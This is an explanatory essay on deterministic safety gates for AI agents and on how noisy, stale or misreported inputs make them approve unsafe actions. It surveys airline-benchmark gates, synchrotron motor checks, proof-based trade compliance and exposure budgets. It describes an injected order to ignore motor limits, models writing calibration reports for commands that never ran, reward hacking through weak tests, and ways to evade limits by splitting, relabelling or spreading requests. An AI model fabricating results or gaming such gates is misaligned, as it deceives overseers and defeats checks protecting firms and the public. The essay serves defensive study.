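# Deterministic AI systems with uncertain or manipulated inputs

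## What a deterministic AI system guarantees, and on what condition

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but a language model that picks each next word by weighted random choice is not. Language models now book flights, move money and run laboratory equipment by calling other software, and many developers have responded by placing a deterministic program between the model and whatever it operates. The program checks each proposed action against fixed rules and data about the world, then allows or blocks it. This makes decisions repeatable, but they are safe only so far as the data are true. Data can be wrong by accident, as when a sensor drifts, or through deliberate manipulation, as when a customer lies about when he bought his ticket.

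Determinism alone does not make a system correct, robust or safe. A program that approves every request is deterministic, and so is one that always computes 2 + 2 as 5. Correctness means that the output matches the specification. Robustness means that small changes in the input do not flip the output, and a deterministic rule can lack it. For example, a rule with a limit of 100 accepts 100.0 but rejects 100.1. Safety means that the harm the rule exists to prevent does not happen in the world after the system acts.

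A deterministic system can make the same mistake every time. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page by the makers of a policy-enforcement tool, reports that a language model translated an airline's written policy into logical rules ten times, and nine of the translations shared a mistake. The policy allows cancellation of business-class bookings, but the faulty rules allowed a cancellation whenever the agent had looked up a business-class booking, even if the passenger was cancelling a different, basic-economy one. All nine rule sets were deterministic and failed the task involving this case on every trial, while a hand-tuned version passed everything.

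Three kinds of AI system are called "deterministic". The most common in recent work is a rule check around a language-model agent, which is a model that acts by calling software tools. The check is ordinary code, but the model's output can be random. The second kind is a neural network run without random sampling. An image classifier computes one fixed function of the picture, and a language model at "temperature zero" always picks the word it scores highest. In practice, hosted language models are not perfectly repeatable even at this setting. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, attribute some small differences between their temperature-zero runs to run-to-run variation, and Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, note that the commercial services they used do not return bit-identical answers. The third kind is a verified controller, a program that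 steers a physical process, such as a motor or a valve, and comes with a mathematical proof that its commands keep the process within bounds. In all three kinds, the repeatability or proof applies to the computation performed on whatever input the system receives.

### The guarantee written out

A gate, written G(r, a), is a check that approves or refuses a proposed action a before it takes effect. The report r is the information about the world that the gate receives from a sensor, a database, a person or another program. The true state x is the set of facts that the action's safety depends on. The developer of a correct gate can promise the following.

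For every r and a: if G(r, a) = approve, then a is safe in a world whose state is r.

If the report r matches the true state x, every action the system approves is safe. If they differ, the system guarantees only that an approved action would be safe if r were the true state. The action may or may not be safe in x.

Suppose a firm has an exposure limit of 100, where exposure is the amount it could lose through the positions it holds. Its true exposure is 95, the report puts it at 80, and a trader proposes a deal that adds 15. The gate computes 80 + 15 = 95 and approves the deal, which takes the firm's true exposure to 110. This is an unsafe approval, meaning approval of an action that is unsafe in the true state. If the true exposure is 80 and the report puts it at 95, the gate refuses a deal that would have kept the firm within its limit, which is a wrongful refusal. Neither error is caused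 by a bug in the gate. Determinism even makes the gate easier to exploit, because anyone who finds one false report that gets an action through can send it again with the same result.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) come close to demonstrating in the laboratory that a deterministic system's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its state. Their agents worked through project plans in which each step had to happen once and in order. A gate with its own record of finished and cancelled steps refused bookings that broke the rules. A script that tried to book every request scored a perfect 1.00 behind a gate with an exact record, while a scripted perfect agent behind a deliberately corrupted module scored 0 out of 15. They ran these tests to validate their scoring software, and 15 episodes is a small sample, but the results depended far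 more on whether the state was correct than on how good the agent was.

Recovering any guarantee when r and x differ requires an assumption about how they differ. The four main causes of the difference require different assumptions.

Noise is random error in measurement or transmission. On the mailing list for EPICS, control software that many physics laboratories use, Mark Rivers described motors creeping past their limit switches. Electrical noise on the line from the controller to the motor driver can cause this because the driver reads the noise as step commands. A controller that tracks position by counting its own pulses would then report the wrong position.

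A stale value was once true, and a mislabelled value is true of something else. According to notes in a code repository at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), staff recalibrated a beamline motor by live command in February 2026 but did not change the settings file. The file still gives about 0.000166 degrees per step, while the running system uses 0.0000793. A gate that took its scale from the file would calculate every rotation as roughly double its real size.

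A misreport is a deliberately false report of the state. In one of the airline tasks on the SASY page, a passenger claims to have booked this morning, but the booking is 13 days old.

The remaining cause is manipulation of the world itself, which differs from the others because the system's reading may be accurate. In the airline policy used in these tests, for example, basic-economy passengers can pay to change cabin, and business-class bookings can be cancelled. Taken literally, these rules let a passenger without grounds for a refund upgrade first and then cancel. The database is correct at each step, but a business-class record no longer shows that the customer bought a flexible ticket, as it was supposed to.

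### What gates are good for

Gates are still useful. If someone disputes a decision, an auditor can rerun the gate on the logged report and action and get the same answer, which nobody can count on with a hosted language model. Engineers can also test all of the gate's boundary cases before anyone relies on it.

The larger advantage of a deterministic gate is that text it does not read cannot change its decisions. Language-model agents are prone to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and puts the monitor wholly outside it, so the model does not need to recognise attacks or obey a safety prompt. A second language model acting as judge does not provide this independence. In SASY's trials, a weak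 judge with the same contextual data as the rules left the overall score at 0.68, the same as with no enforcement. A strong judge reading the plain transcript scored 1.00, level with the hand-tuned rules, but needed a full model call for each decision. These are the vendor's own figures on five tasks, so they deserve some caution.

### Airline bookings

The most careful measurement of what a gate adds comes from a simulated airline help desk. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, pairs the agent with a second language model that plays the customer. The agent gets a written policy and tools that change a booking database. If no part of the trip has been flown, the agent may cancel a booking that was made within the last 24 hours, is for a flight the airline has cancelled, is in business class, or has travel insurance that covers the customer's reason. The cancellation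 tool doesn't check these rules and cancels any booking the agent names. The policy includes a warning about this.

In July 2026 Reddy and colleagues reported running gpt-4o-mini, a small and by then old OpenAI model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. They used a corrected edition, since the Princeton leaderboard page *Benchmark* lists known grading or specification faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, no tool had raised an error and the transcript looked fine, although the database was wrong.

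They then put four gates in front of the tools. The gates refuse cancellations and baggage changes that the policy forbids, baggage changes with the wrong price, any change to the number of passengers, and any write to a record that the agent has not yet read in that session. Each gate is a short function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and uses no model. When a gate refuses, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a repeat with 15 new random seeds per task, the success rate was 30.8% without gates and 43.1% with them. The share of tasks on which the agent would succeed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%, which may matter more to anyone running a help desk.

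The gain also came mostly from the tasks where a gate refused a call, as we would expect if the gates caused it. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, and the interval for that change includes zero.

Reddy and colleagues also audited individual gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution, and the results were less favorable. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were legitimate, so its refusals were deterministic but almost always wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. But removing it from a bundle of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, which doesn't fit that claim very well, though removing any of the others raised success. Perhaps another gate in the bundle caught some of the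 same calls. The audit also covers only refusals, so it doesn't count unsafe approvals. The design allows some of these, because a gate that crashes lets the call through.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They found a benefit in only one domain. They wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, and the replication used new seeds but kept those tasks. They did not test how much a more forceful prompt would have achieved, or how much of the recovery came from the helpful refusal message rather than the block. With a stronger agent, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points, nobody has replicated the result, and the gates did harm on three tasks. In the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already enforce the rules, gates added nothing. Zhang and colleagues separately built a gate from the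 same airline policy and found a similar pattern. The success rate of a 235-billion-parameter agent rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but a 35-billion-parameter agent that seldom broke the policy did not improve.

Where does the cancellation gate get its facts? Mostly from the airline's own records, and this is why it works so well against liars. On the task with the false booking date, agents with the gate succeeded 16 times out of 16 and agents without it at most once in 16. The booking time sits in the database, and the passenger's story never enters the computation. (Newer models may not need the help. In SASY's trials Claude Opus 4.5, with the policy in its prompt and no gate, refused this passenger five times out of five.)

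The insurance rule is different because it depends on a fact that is not in the database. The insurance pays only for health or weather reasons, and the database shows whether the passenger has insurance but not whether he is ill. A gate that takes a tool name, arguments and a database can receive the reason only as an argument that the agent filled in from the conversation, if at all. It therefore cannot detect when an insured passenger invents a fever, however carefully someone writes the rule. Reddy and colleagues restrict their claim to rules that current state and arguments can decide, so it does not cover this case.

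### Motors at a synchrotron

APEXA is a system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays) at Argonne National Laboratory. In APEXA, a language model operates 61 software tools, mainly to process detector data, and can also move beamline motors through EPICS. Before sending any motor command, server code checks five things: whether the target is within the software limits, whether a limit switch is active, whether the move exceeds half of the motor's travel, whether the speed is within bounds, and whether a continuous "jog" stays within its time limit.

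Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 adversarial scenarios, including out-of-range targets, runaway jogs and an injected order to ignore all limits and move to 999, and ran them on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When code enforced the checks, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules appeared only in a safety prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 trials did. Nine of those involved very large single moves and four involved out-of-range targets. Every model had some failures.

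The 15 is a rough measurement, from a single pass, of how models behave when only a prompt restrains them, whereas the zero is a property of the code. Tripathi and colleagues say the zero holds "by construction", and anyone can reproduce it on a laptop without a language model. The suite cannot detect a wrongful refusal, because refusal is the correct outcome in all 50 scenarios. A gate that refused every command would also have scored 0 out of 200.

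The gate cannot detect a false report either. The model supplies the target position, but this does no damage because the target is part of the action, which the gate checks directly. The controller supplies the facts about the motor. In these trials the controller was simulated, so its reports were the true state and the condition r = x held automatically. A real controller's reports may not match the true state. While a motor is "homing" (searching for its reference point), the controller has not yet established the motor's position. Rivers (2014), in *motorApp R6.8 Mclennan PM600 opposite limit datum search mode on linux-arm*, calls the position reported then "potentially meaningless" and argues that the motor software should ignore its limits until homing is over.

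The same facility has had a worse failure, which no check on commands could have stopped because nobody had issued a command. *Motion control failure at APS* (Sluiter, 2006) describes how eight motors on one beamline drove past their limit switches into the mechanical stops. A faulty controller board kept resetting, and each reset sent a stray pulse to every motor, about four steps a second, until somebody cut the power. The X-ray beam punctured a bellows, the vacuum was lost, and the beamline lost three days. The laboratory had relied on that board to stop the motors at the switches. Marty's remedy in the mailing-list thread was an extra limit switch wired to a relay that cuts the motor's power without going through the controller.

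APEXA also has a guard against invented results. Tripathi and colleagues saw models write complete calibration reports, with file sizes and a table of geometry, for commands that had never run. The guard checks the execution record, rather than the model's account, to see whether any tool ran in that turn. If none did, it forces a retry or returns an explicit statement that nothing ran. Tripathi and colleagues caution that this check establishes only that a tool ran, since some fitting procedures report success but return roughly the value they started from.

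### A proof for every trade

The strongest form of the claim comes from a finance paper, *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), which proposes that no AI agent should be able to place an order without a mathematical proof that the order is within the rules. The proposal uses Lean 4, a programming language in which people write theorems. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks their proofs.

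It works in two stages. Compliance officers first write their limits in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic AI, translates the limits into Lean, and the kernel confirms that the result compiles. Later, when a trading agent tries to buy 50,000 shares of Apple, for example, a program called the orchestrator intercepts the order. It combines the order's parameters with data such as the firm's available capital and recent market volatility to form a statement that the order obeys every rule. If the kernel can verify that statement, the order goes to market. Otherwise the system blocks the order and logs the reason.

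Rashie concludes that a firm could run agents while remaining "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". The paper contains no experiment to support this. Its headline speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's testing of Cedar, an access-control language, and nobody measured it on trades. Rashie concedes one serious weakness, the translation from English. If an attacker gets Aristotle to map a forbidden action onto a permitted symbol, the kernel will verify the proof and authorise the violation. The paper proposes a sandbox as the last line of defence to contain the damage, but I doubt this would work here, because an approved order has to leave the sandbox to be useful to the firm.

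Even if the translation is perfect, the system can approve an order that breaks the limit, because the proof relies on records that may be wrong. Suppose the firm's records show 100 million dollars in available capital, which sets the limit at 10 million, and the agent orders 9 million dollars' worth of stock. The kernel correctly verifies that 9 is no more than a tenth of 100. But the records don't yet include this morning's losses, which have reduced the capital to 60 million. The order exceeds the real limit of 6 million even though it has a valid proof of compliance. Lean provides very strong assurance that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the orchestrator takes those premises from a table. The wider debate over provably safe AI includes similar claims about far more ambitious systems.

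### Who supplied the value

The airline gate and the trading gate are strongest where their facts come from records that neither the agent nor the customer can write to. Many actions have no such record. For example, an agent that pays an invoice takes the account number from a document written by a stranger. If the account belongs to a thief, the call that reaches the gate can still be well formed and the amount under the limit.

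Several designs deal with this by tracking provenance, the record of which channels, documents and people a piece of data depends on. *AgentCap* (2026) has developers mark the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and text from retrieved documents as untrusted. A payment can then go through to a recipient the user named, but not to one who appears only in a document. The agent must also declare an intent with each request, but this declaration doesn't count as evidence of good behaviour because the model writes it.

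*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) works out the bookkeeping for each argument of a call. Every value carries its set of sources O, a trust level τ and a set B of outstanding obligations, which are checks still due on it. When the program combines two values, the result carries

⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

A payment instruction that combines an amount from the user with an account number from a document has the document's level of trust, and ordinary processing can never raise it. Before the call runs, the monitor checks that each argument meets the minimum trust for its role and does not come from a forbidden source, and that no obligation is outstanding. Rules need the same protection, because a document can contain a sentence that looks exactly like company policy. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) therefore keeps the real policies in a registry outside the conversation,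 where retrieved text cannot add to them.

This kind of tracking also has to cover earlier steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that checking only the current call can miss a stale memory that influenced it several steps earlier.

Provenance tags record who supplied a value, but the value can still be false. The passenger who invented a fever is a genuine customer, so a tag that names him as the source is accurate. The trust labels can also be wrong. In the scheme above, a developer writes a specification beforehand that sets the trust level of each tool's output. If the specification labels a tool as trusted and that tool passes on strangers' text, the system treats the account number in the thief's invoice as trusted and makes the payment.

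## How random error makes a fixed rule approve unsafe actions

A report can also contain random error even when no one lies, and a fixed rule applied to that report gives a partly random decision.

Let L be the real limit on some quantity, such as exposure, and let x be the value that the quantity would truly have after the proposed action. The gate receives a report r of that value and approves if r is at most L − m. Here m is the margin, the distance between the highest report the gate will approve and the real limit. Suppose r equals x plus an error that follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. The gate approves when the error is no larger than L − m − x, so

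P(approve) = Φ((L − m − x)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

In one example, the limit is 100 and the error is s = 2. One request is unsafe because it would bring exposure to 102, and another is safe because it would bring exposure to 97.

| Margin m | Unsafe request (x = 102) approved | Safe request (x = 97) approved |
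|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 31% |

With no margin, the gate approves about one in six of the unsafe requests. A margin of 4 cuts that to about one in 740, but the gate then refuses more than two thirds of the safe ones. Better measurement reduces both kinds of error. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves s to 1. Even with no margin, the gate then approves only 2.3% of the unsafe requests and 99.9% of the safe ones.

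### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories have dealt with this trade-off for decades. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It covers how to decide whether an item, such as a grocery scale or a sample of waste water, meets a specification. The margin is a "guard band", the chance of an unsafe approval is the "consumer's risk", and the chance of a wrongful refusal is the "producer's risk". Without a guard band, a decision on a reading very close to the limit can be wrong half the time. A guard band lowers one risk and raises the other.

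The industrial standard ISO 14253-1 sets a default guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. In the example, that is a margin of 4, so the gate approves reports up to 96. According to OIML, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit if the errors are Gaussian. The table also shows 2.3% for a margin of 2, but that figure is the chance of approval given the true value, not the chance that the true value is over the limit given the measured value.

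The share of approved actions that are unsafe depends on what people propose, as well as on the gate. Suppose only one request in ten is safe (at 97) and the rest are at 102. A gate with no margin still stops 84% of the unsafe requests, yet 60% of what it approves is unsafe. With a margin of 2 the share is 23%, and with a margin of 4 it is 4%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a simpler version for language models whose mathematical answers go through an imperfect checker. If a fraction α of the answers is right, and the checker passes all of those plus a fraction ε of the wrong ones, then the wrong share of what passes is

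(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε),

which rises as α falls. So a gate that has worked well for years in front of careful traders may do badly in front of a weak agent, or one that always plans right up to the limit, although nobody has touched the gate.

A guard band can also extend past a limit, to protect against false findings of a violation. The OIML guide gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more. This reduces wrongful tickets but lets some speeders go. The guide treats the choice between these errors as a business or policy decision, and the mathematics can't settle it. In *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gives accredited laboratories worked examples of rules that accept an item only if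 the probability of false acceptance stays below a stated maximum.

All of this assumes that the error is random and does not depend on the gate. An informed attacker who can choose the size of the error will choose one larger than the margin.

### Trying again

When a gate refuses a request, the agent can usually submit it again. If each submission triggers a fresh reading with an independent error, and one attempt passes with probability p, then at least one of N attempts passes with probability

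1 − (1 − p)^N.

With no margin, the request at 102 has a 97% chance of being approved at least once in 20 attempts. A margin of 2 lowers that chance to 37%, and a margin of 4 lowers it to 2.7%. An agent with no bad intent can make these attempts through an ordinary retry loop of the kind engineers write to handle dropped network connections. Keeping the risk over 20 attempts to 2.3% takes a margin of about 4.1, roughly double what a single attempt needs for the same risk.

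Retries also help safe requests pass. With a margin of 4, the request at 97 passes 31% of the time on one attempt but 99.9% of the time within 20. A wide margin with unlimited retries is therefore defensible, but it uses the data poorly because the gate acts on its most favourable reading and discards the others. If the gate averaged the same 20 readings, it could drop the margin altogether, and the unsafe request would pass about 4 times in a million and the safe one practically always. A gate that cannot average readings can at least keep its first refusal in force until the underlying state changes.

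### Searching among options

A planner can get the same advantage without repeating itself. Suppose it has ten different options that would each bring exposure to 102, and each report has its own independent error. With no margin, at least one of the ten passes with probability 82%. If the planner picks the option with the lowest report, that report averages 98.9, which is under the limit, but the true value is still 102. This can happen when the planner is only looking for a plan that satisfies the constraint, as its developer asked.

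Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect in businesses where analysts estimate the value of several projects and management picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project, which is correct on average. The chosen project's true value is at most that of the best one. The chosen project's estimate is therefore too high on average, unless the errors never affect the choice. With three projects that are all truly worth zero, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten projects it averages 1.54, and multiplying this by the s of 2 in the exposure example gives the shortfall of about 3.1 found there.

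The effect weakens when the options differ a lot, because noise then seldom changes which one ranks highest. Smith and Winkler found an error in their simulation, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of the simulated figures for this case, but the pattern held.

Their remedy is to write down, before looking at the estimates, how the true values are likely to be spread (a prior), combine this with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by the results. Suppose past experience shows that the true values of a planner's options are spread around 102 with a standard deviation of 2, the same as that of the error in the reports. The best estimate of an option's true value is then halfway between 102 and the report. A report of 98.9 becomes an estimate of about 100.5, and the gate should refuse. If the prior is right, this works however many options the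 planner searched. But the gate's owner needs a source for the prior, and a record of what human traders proposed is a poor guide to what an optimiser will propose.

### Measurements on AI systems

The most direct recent measurement of this effect is in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). Hu and Tang let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, a small test set scored them, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. The acceptance rule was deterministic, but the scores it used were noisy. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 separate questions to estimate their true performance.

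In a preregistered experiment with 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on separate ones. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change within the noise. The loops did help on another task, where real accuracy rose by 14 to 24 points. But in the earlier exploratory runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the version they were meant to replace, so the rule was mostly choosing among harmful changes.

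Hu and Tang found the same thing in GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts automatically. When GEPA started from one of its own best programs and used 16 validation questions, its scores showed gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

They also tried stricter acceptance rules, which serve as margins here, but the results were disappointing. On one task, a standard significance test produced 7.4 and 12.3 points less real improvement for the two model sizes than keeping whichever version scored better. A Bayesian rule in the spirit of Smith and Winkler ended 2.1 points behind the simple rule, although the 95% interval runs from −4.3 to +0.1. The theory behind these rules assumes fresh questions in every round, but the loops reused the same ones. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average exaggeration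 with a tenth of the loop's nominal evaluation budget, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. This corrects the estimate of progress but does not stop the loop from accepting bad changes.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those judgments. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was that low because Zhou had the model answer without working through the problems, to leave plenty of room for error. When the model could reason normally, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to roughly 10 points. The inflation in acceptance disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, but it reappeared, even without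 training, when Zhou selected the answers the judge rated highest. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%.

The judge tended to accept wrong answers that looked plausible, so its mistakes were not random in the way the formulas above require. The model learned to produce more of these answers.

### When errors are not independent

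The approval formula involves a single error, so it holds whether or not errors are correlated. The results for retries, searching and averaging assume that errors are independent. The next table gives the chance that the request at 102 passes with no margin when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of 20 attempts passes | At least one of 10 options passes | Average of 20 readings passes |
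|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 82% | 0.0004% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 54% | 8% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors make retries and searches less dangerous, but they also make averaging much less useful. At a correlation of 1, a request either passes every time or never passes, so retrying it doesn't help. But anyone who finds one of the 16% of requests that pass can reuse it indefinitely. Correlation also weakens the optimizer's curse, because an error shared by all options doesn't affect which one the planner picks, though it still moves all of them past the limit.

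Software tests behave much more like the bottom row than the top one. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used a language model to look for faulty program fixes that would still pass the tests on 49 coding tasks. Each of three runs found such fixes for just under 60% of the tasks. If success had been independent between runs and equally likely on every task, the three runs together would have found them for more than 90% of the tasks. They found them for about 70%, as one would expect if some tests are weak in every run and others consistently catch faulty fixes.

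Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such persistent errors affect a model in training. Small coding models earned a reward whenever their programs passed a task's tests. One run used the original tests, about three per task, and a parallel run used about a hundred stricter ones. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so more training could not average the error away. In the main model family, roughly half of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. Yet the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than those trained on the stricter ones, and the rate of false passes did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang interprets this as training selecting mistakes the models already made, with no sign that they learned to exploit the tests. The models were small and the training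 was short, so the result provides little evidence about stronger agents.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training against imperfect checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. In one of the studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without reversals. In another, Egashira and colleagues planted a single error, a false pass for answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a planted error fired only half the time, the model did not exploit it, which suggests that an optimiser benefits more from reliable errors than from random ones.

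### Delay and drift

A stale report adds to the random error. Suppose exposure follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 1 over one minute. Variances add, so a report that is 12 minutes old has a variance of 4 from measurement and 12 from delay, and s rises from 2 to 4. The request at 102 then passes 31% of the time with no margin and 6.7% of the time with a margin of 4, which is about 50 times as often as with a fresh report and the same margin. A gate can allow for this by widening the margin as the report ages, or by refusing to act on reports older than a set limit.

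Delay causes a different failure when several agents share one record. If exposure is 80 and five agents each propose a deal of 15 before the record updates, the gate computes 95 five times and approves all five deals, which raises true exposure to 155. This happens without any measurement error, and no sensible margin would have prevented it. The usual fix is for the gate to reserve the amount when it approves a deal, so the second request starts from 95.

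Drift is an error that keeps the same sign, such as a sensor that reads a little lower every month. If reports are too low by b on average, the approval formula becomes

Φ((L − m − x + b)/s).

A downward drift of 4 cancels a margin of 4, and the request at 102 again passes 15.9% of the time. Delayed reports have the same effect when exposure is rising steadily. If it rises by half a unit a minute, a 12-minute-old report is 6 too low, and the request passes half the time even with a margin of 4. Averaging doesn't help, because every reading contains the same error. Guard bands don't cover this error either, since OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic effect it knows of. The gate's owner has to compare the sensor with a trusted reference at intervals and increase the margin by the most the sensor could drift between comparisons. This requires a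 bound on the error rather than a probability.

A fixed checker's accuracy can change when the things it checks change. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. If an operator measured the 68% rate and then upgraded the agent to the stronger model, the checker would approve 83% of the agent's wrong answers.

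## How misreported exposure gets past a limit

Exposure limits encourage misreports too large for any safety margin to cover, because the party that wants to act often supplies much of the information about how much harm the action could do.

### The calculation, step by step

A requester declares an action by giving its size v and its type t. The gate then prices the possible loss, for example as c = v × q(t), where q(t) is the fraction of the money that the firm would lose if an action of that type went wrong. It adds this charge to the running total E of earlier charges, and approves the action if

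E + c ≤ L,

where L is the limit.

Suppose a company allows its purchasing agents $100,000 of exposure a day and has already used $80,000. It counts final payments in full (q = 1) and refundable ones at a tenth of their value (q = 0.1). An agent wants to make a final payment of $50,000. If the agent honestly declares the payment as final, the total would be $130,000, so the gate blocks the payment.

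If the agent understates the payment as $20,000, the total comes to exactly $100,000 and the gate approves it. The false figure gets through only when nothing compares the declared amount with the actual payment. A gate can prevent this by reading the amount from the payment instruction itself, just as APEXA's checks read the motor's target from the command.

The agent could instead declare the true size but call the payment refundable. The charge drops to $5,000 and the total to $85,000, while the true exposure is still $130,000. A false type is harder to catch than a false size, because a refund depends on a contract or the recipient's good faith, and the payment instruction shows neither.

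Splitting $50,000 into fifty payments of $1,000 doesn't change a plain sum. But many systems don't count small actions, so that people don't have to review every coffee order. If this gate ignores payments of up to $1,000, its total stays at $80,000 after all fifty payments.

Spreading exposure across several running totals can keep each one under its limit. A borrower with five lenders, each with a limit of $100,000, can borrow $90,000 from each. Every lender compares an accurate figure of $90,000 with its limit and approves the loan, and the borrower ends up owing $450,000. The same thing happens inside one firm if a customer opens five accounts and the gate keeps a separate total for each.

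A requester can also hide that losses tend to occur together. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 in advance to each of ten suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of failing to deliver. If the failures are independent, the firm has only a 1.3% chance of losing more than $30,000. If all ten suppliers secretly depend on the same factory and fail only when it does, the firm has a 10% chance of losing the full $100,000. Each supplier's stated risk is correct in both cases, and the average loss is $10,000 in both, so a gate that checks each supplier separately would treat them the same. Trading firms' losses also become linked when they crowd into the same positions. In a synthetic simulation of two trading agents in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), crowding raised the risk of both suffering heavy losses at once from 39.2% to 79.3%.

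### Ten coupons instead of one refund

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies insurance methods to agents that issue refunds, change databases or book flights. The agent has no passwords and can only submit proposals. A deterministic program sorts each proposal into one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. For the riskier classes, the program sets a reserve. This is its estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe substitute, such as drafting a refund for a human to approve, plus an allowance for error in the estimate. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the program deducts it and issues a token for that one action. The token becomes invalid if the data used to calculate the reserve change before the agent uses the token. If the budget is too small, the program carries out the safe substitute or asks a human.

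The mathematical guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions. If each reserve is large enough with probability at least 1 − αₛ, given everything that has happened so far, then all of them are large enough together with probability at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

To keep the total chance of failure to 5% over 100 actions, each reserve must cover 99.95% of cases. This bound holds even if losses are dependent, as long as each reserve is right given what has already happened. A misreported type or a hidden connection between losses can make a reserve wrong.

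Chen tested whether an agent could lower the reserve by presenting the same loss in a different form. With a budget of 500, the program set a reserve of 675 for a $500 refund and did not pay it directly. But it treated coupons of up to $50 as harmless and set their reserve at zero, so ten $50 coupons went through and gave away the same $500.

The repair prices the accumulated amount. The program adds up everything the same merchant has given the same customer within a rolling time window. If this comes to E dollars, the total reserve is

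1.5 × (E − 50) for E above 50, and zero otherwise.

The tenth coupon brings the total reserve to 675, the same as for the refund. This alone would not stop the scheme, because the program would keep paying until the budget ran out. Seven coupons need a reserve of 450, which fits within the budget of 500, so the customer would still collect $350. Chen therefore added a rule that prices the whole bundle before paying any part of it, and with both rules in force the program paid nothing. But to apply the second rule, the program must recognise the bundle at the start. If the coupons arrive one at a time over an afternoon, with nothing to mark them as a set, the first seven would presumably still pass.

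The repair also depends on knowing who the customer is. Chen calls the merchant, customer and time window together an "underwriting boundary", and the companion theory paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds up exposure within each boundary. Chen says the theory rules out gains from splitting within a single boundary. But someone with ten customer accounts has ten boundaries and can collect one free coupon in each. Once a rule stops splitting, the obvious next step is to spread requests across accounts, which works unless the firm can link them.

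Chen also tested a false action type. An agent used a general-purpose tool to send the database command that deletes a table. The program classified the action by the tool, as an ordinary external commitment, so it set a reserve of 230 and let the command run. The correct class carries a reserve of 1,000, which would have led to a refusal. The fix is to read the command itself and look it up in a fixed table. Chen notes that this covers only the database commands in the test, and the program that keeps the running totals also exists only as a test version.

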